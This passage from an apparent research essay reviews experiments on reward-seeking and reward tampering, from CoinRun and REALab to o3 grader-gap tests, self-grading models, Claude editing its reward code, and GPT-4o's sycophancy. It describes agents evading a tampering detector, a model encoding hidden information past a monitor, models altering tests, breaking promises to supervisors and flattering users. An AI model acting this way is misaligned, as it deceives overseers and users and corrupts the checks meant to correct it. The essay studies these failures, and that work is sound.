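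They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

*CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their trained agents missed a visible coin less often than one they couldn't see, so the agents may have pursued the coin to some extent.

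The failures became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and rarer still with more. At 2%, an agent that always runs right would miss the coin in only about 0.9% of all training levels, assuming it hits a random coin about 55% of the time, yet training moved the agents away from this strategy. That supports the argument that reward has an advantage over proxies that occasionally fail to accompany it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

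Exceptions were less effective in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in regions of different sizes around the corner. The agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, so we can't treat the 2% from CoinRun as a general rule.

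Two further tests show how odd a learned proxy can be. In one, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line, so training gave the agent no basis for preferring the colour or the shape. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.

In the other experiment, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Keys had only been a means to reward, but the agent still pursued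 them when they were no longer useful. A smile agent might similarly keep gathering an audience without telling any jokes.

### Two proxies in one agent

PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and Langosco and colleagues checked what each had learned in CoinRun. They showed the value function 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its forecasts were much higher for images from the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

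They then made the end wall permeable. The value function's forecasts were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed them would have stayed there. But the agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to predict reward at the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

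This complicates the dispute over whether an agent's learned values or its predictions of reward would determine what it does. A smile agent trained this way could have a value function that responds to the button and a policy that responds to bored faces. We could then learn little from the value function about what the agent would do in a new situation. In an agent that plans with its value function, as AlphaZero does, the value function and the behavior couldn't diverge in quite this way.

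"Move right" might also be only a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose testing this by comparing how well two sets of hypotheses predict an agent's path. In one set, the agent is heading for a particular square, and in the other it reacts to whatever is directly in front of it by a fixed rule. If the first set predicts the path better, they count the agent as pursuing a goal.

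Researchers used a small grid to calculate the probability that a given path came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for one that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route. But the researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the CoinRun agents pursue a goal or follow a reflex of moving right, which would also take a character through a permeable wall.

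### Agents that can reach their reward process

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built a demonstration in which the agent can interfere with its reward, which CoinRun does not allow. The agent, a simplified version of AIXI that can run in a web browser, searches a grid for a dispenser that gives reward. The grid also contains a tile that sets every later reward to about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely.

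The agent plans six steps ahead. It looks for the dispenser until the tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile and does nothing useful afterwards. The planning horizon limits tampering much as it did in the example of the arm and the button. But Aslanides programmed the agent to maximise predicted reward, and its model must already have included the tile's effect for the agent to head there before trying it. The demonstration illustrates the theory of such planners but is not evidence about what training produces.

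*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a better test because its agents have to learn to tamper. In its simulated 3D world, the reward signal passes through two blocks on the floor, and the distance between them encodes the number that the training algorithm receives. An agent can push the blocks or carry them away, and moving either one corrupts the current reading and all later ones.

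In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared several agents on this task. The paper counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10, and measured performance by the apples the agent actually collected.

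| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning with a secure reward signal | 6% | 14.8 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

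The agent with a secure reward signal gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is roughly how often an agent knocks into them by accident. The ordinary learner went directly to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Its exact rate of 78% is uncertain because it varied by about 20% across three training runs, but that variation is far too small to explain the difference from 6%.

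The penalty produced the most worrying result in the table. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to detect tampering, and it caught every episode of an ordinary tampering agent that it hadn't seen before. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the network detected signs of tampering, and stopped the episode if it estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%. Training against the detector taught a new agent to get past it by turning back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

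The agents in REALab could discover all this by bumping into blocks, much as Olds's rats came across their pedal. REALab therefore doesn't test Turner's claim about an agent that learns what the button does before touching it.

### Asking about one action and taking another

The approval agents in the table, which learn with a discount factor of 0, mostly gathered apples as intended. They picked up a block if their route took them right next to it, because this immediately raised their approval score, but they didn't make detours to reach blocks.

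Decoupled approval also removes the immediate gain. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for a score on the other. Training then updates the policy only for the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the smile agent is equally likely to tell a joke, which a person would score at 0.9, or lean on a lever, which she would score at 0.1. Leaning on the lever also adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. With ordinary approval, the lever gets 10.1 and the joke gets 0.9, so the agent learns to lean on the lever. With decoupled approval, the agent is leaning on the lever half the time whichever action it asks about, so both average scores rise by 5, to 5.9 for the joke and 5.1 for the lever. The joke stays ahead by 0.8, as it would if the lever didn't affect the scores.

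Like past rewards in a policy-gradient update, the corruption doesn't depend on the action being evaluated, so its average contribution to the update is zero. Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every possible answer. The proof doesn't apply if the agent can raise the scores of particular actions, for example by persuading the person that levers are good. If the agent can overwrite every answer with the same number, no algorithm can learn from the answers.

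The good returns in the table also depend on high-quality approval scores, which came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the same task with secure rewards.

### When short-sighted updates produce far-sighted behaviour

These designs rely on a discount factor of 0 to stop agents from preparing for later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this in the experiments that Carlsmith describes. Their agent plays a game against its own previous move:

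| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should still defect.

The policy in this test was a single adjustable number that set the probability of defecting. REINFORCE on its own learned to defect. Adding an outer loop of population-based training, which regularly replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, often led the learners to cooperate instead. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

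There are two possible explanations for why the outer loop produced cooperation. One is that it compares learners after several steps, by which time the benefits of cooperating have arrived. The other also covers the cooperation that appeared when the loop compared learners after every step, using only the latest reward. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to score 0 while habitual defectors score −0.5, and the loop copies the cooperators. Krueger and colleagues separated the two explanations by using REINFORCE as the outer loop instead, and this version produced cooperation only when it added up rewards over more than one step.

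The same correlation explains why some Q-learners cooperated without any outer loop, which happened in three of five runs. Suppose a share x of such an agent's experiences with each action came after the same action. Its estimates are then

defecting: 0.5 − x  cooperating: x − 1

If the previous move is equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, x is 0.5 and defecting looks better by 0.5. Cooperating looks better once x is above 0.75, a share an agent can easily exceed if it mostly repeats its previous move.

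As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. This mostly removed the cooperation, although up to 20% remained when a population of ten was compared at every step. The remedy didn't work in a more realistic test with a simulated news service, where a network predicted which kind of article a user would click on. The articles it showed also changed users' interests and their willingness to return. The outer loop made the predictions improve faster, but it also made the users change faster, even though nobody had rewarded the network for changing them.

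The smile agent could likewise end up with an easily amused audience, even if each update counts only the present smile. This would require a selection process that favours agents with such audiences, but not a plan to change people, which a policy consisting of one number can't contain.

### MONA and the price of short sight

The more recent experiment comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", combines a discount factor of 0 with approval for an action's expected usefulness. The method aims to prevent agents from learning tricks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the fact that it is off.

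One of Farquhar and colleagues' three tests uses a small agent that has to push one box into a hole on a grid. It gets a reward of 1 for doing so and a penalty of 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. Ignoring discounting, this is worth doing if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration and varied how many steps ahead were counted. With long horizons the agent blocked the camera, but with MONA's horizon of one step it pushed in one box as intended.

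The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in tasks of two steps:

- In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well in training and badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training and better on the proper tests.
- In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In these invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't notice. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without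 knowing the nationality.

Both methods used the same feedback at each step, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. This is good evidence that not counting them can stop an agent from learning to prepare a trick. It doesn't stop single-step tricks, so the programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

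A drawback of MONA is that the agent can learn only what its overseer can appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught it. In the grid test, when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, which brought it closer to the horizons at which it blocks the camera. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was some horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose tricks they thought people could still detect and correct.

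Checking how an action turns out before approving it can undo MONA's benefit, even if it reduces this drawback. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based the approval on the result. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy through its tone, which again conveyed the applicant's nationality. Trainers could also undo the benefit by accident if they trained many agents with MONA and kept whichever earned the most total reward. That selection would add an outer loop much like the one Krueger and colleagues tested.

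### Agents trained on smiles

People have also used smiles in training, though in simpler systems than Turner's. In 2018 Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded the facial expressions of people looking at sketches by a drawing program. They trained a network to predict these expressions and used it to steer the program towards sketches that should please people. New viewers rated the resulting sketches more highly and reacted to them with more positive expressions.

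A year later, Dean Zadok and two Microsoft researchers, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor, trained a network on people's spontaneous smiles and used its predictions as a reward to encourage an agent to explore a simulated environment. The agent covered more ground and had fewer collisions than agents trained with other methods.

Both projects show that smiles can be a useful training signal. They provide little evidence about what a smile-trained agent would value, because each used a reward model in place of a person. The exploring agent encountered no one who could smile. It learned to seek the kinds of views that had made people smile, so it already pursued something associated with smiles, but it had no opportunity to choose a smile over its reward.

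### Agents with no concept of reward

The CoinRun agent sees one picture of the game at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. The reward doesn't appear in the picture. The agent's value function forecasts the reward, but the agent couldn't learn from its input that a training program exists or that the reward is a number someone could change. It can't choose between the coin and the reward because it can't represent that choice. Its failure to learn about the coin shows that an agent can learn a proxy instead of what earns reward, but not that it would keep the proxy after learning how its reward works.

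The REALab agents come closer, since their input includes the reading from the blocks. An agent that carries the blocks away might be trying to raise the reading, or it might just have a habit of picking up blocks. Researchers could test this by freezing the agent's weights and connecting the reading to something else, such as a lever. An agent that was trying to raise the reading might leave the blocks and look for what now controls it, while an agent with a habit would keep carrying them. Even a positive result would apply only to an agent that learned about the reading by changing it, since none of these small agents had learned anything about rewards before training.

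## Experiments with language models

Language models have already learned a great deal about rewards, tests and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so they resemble Turner's agent more closely than the small agents did. Researchers can also change what a model believes about its reward by training it on text. In these experiments, the reward usually comes from a grader, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code, rather than from the person with the button.

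### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers graders in training and in tests, as well as monitors that watch a model in use.

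A model that aims to help the user and one that aims for a high grade write the same program whenever the grader rewards helpful programs, so watching a model work isn't enough to tell which aim it has. The model's written reasoning is only partly useful, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Turner adds that a line such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AIs talk in the model's training text.

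Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's belief and looked for a change in behaviour. They generated thousands of fake news articles, memos and academic papers that present a false claim as fact, then trained the model to predict this text. After such training, a model tends to treat the claim as true. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, not how an AI behaves, because the model might have copied any behaviour they described.

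Suppose we teach the smile agent that the person at the button rewards puns, and it starts telling more puns. It might want button presses, or it might have concluded that the audience likes puns too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law.

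Their solution is to set two parties against each other. One copy of the smile agent would learn that the person at the button rewards puns while the audience prefers slapstick, and another copy would learn the reverse. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they write the measure as

grader gap = rate(f | grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − rate(f | grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

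where f is a feature of the model's output, such as a pun. If the first copy tells puns 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. An agent that follows the audience has a negative gap. An agent that jokes from habit tells equally many puns in both cases and has a gap of zero, though an agent that has forgotten the lesson would too.

This design can separate two possible aims, which the devaluation tests on rats can't do. Each copy learns that the grader and the other party want opposite things, so it can't satisfy both.

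The actual experiment used three choices of Python style as features: building a list in one line or with a longer loop, using double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting them stop the program. These choices hardly affect whether a program works. The other parties were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, half about each of two parties.

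Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A change from 50% to 60% equals a change from 90% to about 93% in log-odds, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For example, in the version trained to please the grader, the measure put the grader 81 points above the users for one-line lists.

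The version that pleased users did worse on the other three sets of tasks, slightly favouring the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader, and the extra training reduced that preference without reversing it. So the measure seems more reliable for comparing two versions of one model than for establishing which party a model favours.

They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Redwood had rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models had learned to alter the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the gap for one-line lists, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi K2.5.

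The fake documents never mentioned the cheats, and writing lists in one line doesn't help anyone cheat, so learning only a few tricks for getting past tests would not lead a model to change its style to suit the grader. The rise in gpt-oss-120b is therefore good evidence that training on cheats can teach a model something more general.

### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested these versions on 14 sets of coding tasks.

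On average, the grader's advantage over every other party grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. A model that had only become more responsive to whatever it read would probably have followed the other parties more strongly too.

The estimated probability that the grader's advantage over each party had grown, averaged over all 14 sets, was above 99.9%. But in coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that its advantage over the users had grown was only 17%.

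The late checkpoint might also have remembered the documents better while it worked. In one group of tasks, it mentioned their content in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model correctly recalled somebody's preference, the grader's advantage still grew on average. I don't find this very reassuring, because the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten task sets. When asked directly, all four checkpoints remembered well what the documents had taught them, which is better evidence that differences in memory don't explain the growth.

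The result comes from one training run on mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If someone used it on a new model and found no gap, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or had not learned what the documents and training were meant to teach.

### A promise to a supervisor

Choosing quotation marks to please a grader is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model has to use a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but to get the necessary access, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table below shows how often it did.

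| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In another test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

A model that cared only about finishing tasks would break its promise in both conditions. The checkpoint from late in training usually kept its promise when the grader wanted honesty, even though the leadership wanted the task finished.

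The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate before it had learned from any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. Perhaps it already expected graders to reward finished tasks. The documents about an honest grader produced the big change. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

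In one transcript, chosen as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that the grader runs tests, that an honest admission would fail them, and that it should make the promise and use the tool anyway.

### Wanting the grade or using it

Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. For example, a smile agent that wanted billions of future smiles would also side with the person at the button if it expected her to retrain it if it didn't. A positive gap is therefore evidence against a pure habit or a simple liking for the audience's smiles, but it is consistent with several other motives.

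The model might also just treat the grader as the proper judge of its work. Similarly, a student taking an exam might follow the examiner's instructions instead of the head teacher's without loving marks or having a secret plan.

An experiment could separate some of these motives by teaching the model that its grade will have no further effect, because its weights are frozen and nobody will look at the score. A model that follows the grader to avoid retraining would then have no reason to follow it, while one that values the grade itself would still do so. The researchers would have to make the model believe this, and a model that has learned to act as though someone is always scoring it might keep following the grader out of habit.

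### Putting the preferences in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the two parties' preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Both the early and late checkpoints moved towards whatever the grader was supposed to like, but the results didn't show which moved more. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the grader's advantage over the users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one. When they appeared in higher-priority instructions, the gaps between grader and users were larger at the early checkpoint. Of five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint was ahead on two, and they tied on one.

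A model can recognise the conflict in the prompt as a test. In one case, a model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that. The measure counts this as loyalty to the users, although the model was seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues also fault the prompt method for not showing the growth in reward-seeking they expected. This is partly circular, since they use the document method to show that the growth is real. A sceptic could fairly say that only one of the two methods shows a trend. I still think the document method is better, because the prompt results changed with the position of the text and the late checkpoint had become worse at following instructions in general. Both problems would distort the comparison even if reward-seeking hadn't grown.

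### Models that set their own reward

The o3 checkpoints could please the grader but couldn't choose their own grade in these tests. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models that power. They start with a short proof. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. In every situation, the agent can also take an action that sets its observed reward to 1. The best available return after this action exceeds the best available return after any honest action by at least

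1 − r

The manipulating agent receives 1 now and the honest agent at most r. From the next step on, either agent can manipulate forever, so their future rewards are worth the same. If honest work earns 0.6, manipulating is better by at least 0.4, whatever the discount factor. Unlike building the smile agent's arm, this manipulation works immediately, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward should choose it.

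To see whether training would lead to this policy, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The three versions of the training differed as follows:

| Version | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
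| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade versions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from letting the model's own grade set the reward in Selfgrade. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest. Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with a score of about 0.20 in the Control version.

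The 0.55 doesn't necessarily reflect dishonesty. The external score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. The Honest version also didn't train models to grade honestly. Once the answer is fixed, the reward doesn't depend on the grade, so the average update to the grade is zero and any overconfidence the model started with can remain. Past rewards drop out of a policy-gradient update for the same reason.

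The additional inflation of about 0.37 in the Selfgrade version could also occur without a desire for reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give itself 0.6 or 1, and the trainers subtract the average, 0.8, from each grade. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier examples, each grade of 1 raises its own logit by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, and each grade of 0.6 lowers its own by the same amount. Training therefore pushes the model towards always writing 1, even if the model has no information about what the number does.

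The model could give itself full marks without neglecting the task, because a good answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as a bad answer with that grade. The reward no longer favoured good answers, but Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. The experiment therefore shows that a model will learn to use a reward process that its trainers let it control, as Olds's rats learned to use the pedal. It doesn't show whether the model would give up a good answer to keep its high grade.

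### From flattery to tampering

In an older experiment, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns mild forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. They trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The model first got reward for agreeing with a user's political views, and later for things like falsely marking checklist items as complete. The researchers then gave it a task unlike any in its training, in which it could edit what looked like the code for its own reward.

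In 32,768 attempts, the model edited that code 45 times, or about once in 730. In seven of those cases it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model that hadn't been through the series never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. Further training against flattery and the other early forms of cheating made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

People often quote a figure of seven or eight, which is close to the number of concealed cases and well below the total. Turner cites eight in about 33,000 and takes the result as support for his view, since the model had an easy opportunity to tamper and almost never used it. Denison and colleagues stressed that the model edited its reward at all, because they had never rewarded it for doing so. These readings are compatible, since the experiment shows that learned cheating can extend to the reward process even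 though this model didn't reliably seek control of it. The case is artificial, because the designers arranged the earlier tasks to lead towards tampering, and the model they used is now very old.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that discovered ways to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments went on to misbehave in quite different ways in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes this result and an attempt to reproduce it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. A pure reward-seeker has no obvious reason to misbehave where nothing rewards it. Anthropic's finding therefore suggests another possible outcome for the smile agent, in which learning to fake smiles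 makes it less trustworthy in general.

Golechha and colleagues trained four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, on difficult programming problems with three known ways to make the tests report success. For some models, the prompts described these cheats and included a request not to use them. Others learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

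All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with prompts. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did. Misbehaviour elsewhere was much less consistent. In one run with documents, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases overall, but in 65% of cases in a test where it could frame a colleague and only 4% in a test about disrupting a monitor. Versions trained on the same problems with the cheats disabled also came to misbehave slightly more, so cheating can't account for all of the change.

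In two of the models, reading the documents increased misbehaviour even before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. The effect makes it harder to separate what a model learns by cheating from what it learns by reading about cheats.

Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With the penalty, models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Models misbehaved more in other tests when they were trained without the penalty and reasoned openly about the cheat. This may be because a model that cheats by rote learns less about what kind of agent it is. If so, the thoughts that accompany a rewarded action may affect how the training generalises, as Turner's account predicts.

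Other researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of coding tasks, without hints or documents. Both models discovered ways to cheat on their own, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. The models also cheated more in some unfamiliar tasks. Yet the researchers found almost no wider misbehaviour, even when they told the models during training that cheating was terrible and then rewarded it anyway.

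These models didn't pursue reward relentlessly either. In a maze task, they could have searched the files for the code that set their reward and exploited it. They rarely looked, though they did exploit the code the few times they found it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a collection of cheating methods and a mild tendency to use them, though longer or better training might have produced something more general.

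EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difference between families of models. After fine-tuning on some kinds of cheating, gpt-oss models used other kinds more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a progression in which repeated training against an imperfect evaluator turns a single shortcut into a general way of pursuing whatever that evaluator rewards. The experiments support parts of this, but they don't show that one step reliably leads to the next. A model can readily please a grader when it knows what the grader wants, yet make little effort to find out when it doesn't. This might explain how Højmark and colleagues' gpt-oss model could respond strongly to the grader despite the lack of curiosity seen in the maze. A smile agent of this kind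 would tell whatever jokes it thought the person at the button liked, but might never look for the wire.

### Turner's test for a reward optimiser

Turner has published conditions under which he would accept that training had produced an agent that mainly wants its reward signal. Someone has to publish a credible result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

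- When it has a clear choice between more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across a variety of tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward, and doesn't just find an unintended way to complete the task.

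No experiment described here meets all three.

| System | Chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time | Standard training | Acted on the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late o3 checkpoint | Not shown | Yes | Not in the grader-gap tests |
| Models that grade themselves | Not tested | Mostly, though the trainers gave the models control of their reward | Yes |
| Claude after the 2024 curriculum | No, it edited its reward in about 0.1% of attempts | No | Yes, rarely |
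| Models trained on coding tasks with loopholes | Not shown across varied tasks | Partly, though the trainers chose tasks with loopholes | Arguably, when they altered the tests |

In the promise test, the model could finish the task by breaking its promise. It didn't have to give up the task for reward, so the 87% can't be compared with Turner's threshold. A simpler test by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether a model would make that sacrifice. A user asks for an odd number, and a stray note in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even ones. In one example, the late checkpoint answered 4. On the team's wider set of tests for reward-seeking, however, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader only 39–42% of the time.

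It is less clear whether altering a test counts as acting on the reward signal. If a model makes a test always report success, it gets high reward whether or not it solves the problem, so this is wireheading by the definition used here. Turner's term "specification gaming" fits a model that writes in the answers the tests expect, but changing the tests seems close to his example of deceiving the process that assigns reward. I think some systems have met the condition of acting on the reward signal, and that the main obstacle now is the requirement of a consistent choice across varied tasks.

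Turner also made a prediction about a stricter version of the test, which requires evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stories about reward-seeking AIs in the text the model first learned from. Repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI would be one way to provide this evidence. Olmo 3's whole training process is public, so somebody with enough computing power could remove the text about AI, train the model again and give it the same coding tasks.

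## Observations of language models in training and use

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had rewarded partly for getting a thumbs-up from users. This version resembles Turner's smile agent more than any other widely used AI system does, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Observations like this involve capable models in realistic situations, but the observers usually can't change one factor while keeping the rest the same, which Højmark and colleagues were able to do with beliefs about the grader.

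### Rewarding a thumbs-up

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For the update discussed in that post, it added a signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI presumably used the ratings to build a reward model, though it didn't describe this step.

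The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI initially attributed this to several changes, including the new signal, that had each looked useful but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in how much each signal counts can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.69. If clicks make up 50%, the honest answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. The two answers get equal rewards when clicks make up 40%, and above that training favours flattery.

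OpenAI's own tests mostly looked good before the release, but none of them measured flattery. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials partly count thumbs-ups, so they are a poor way to detect when thumbs-ups no longer match good answers. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early use had made the problem clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

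*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment in which Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, said he thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should be a better target than a single click, but it is close to the one Hibbard gave up in 2012, because a machine can achieve it by making people easier to satisfy.

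This was specification gaming, since users still chose freely what to click. It is less clear whether the model was aiming to please the user, aiming to get a thumbs-up, or had no aim and had just learned an agreeable style.

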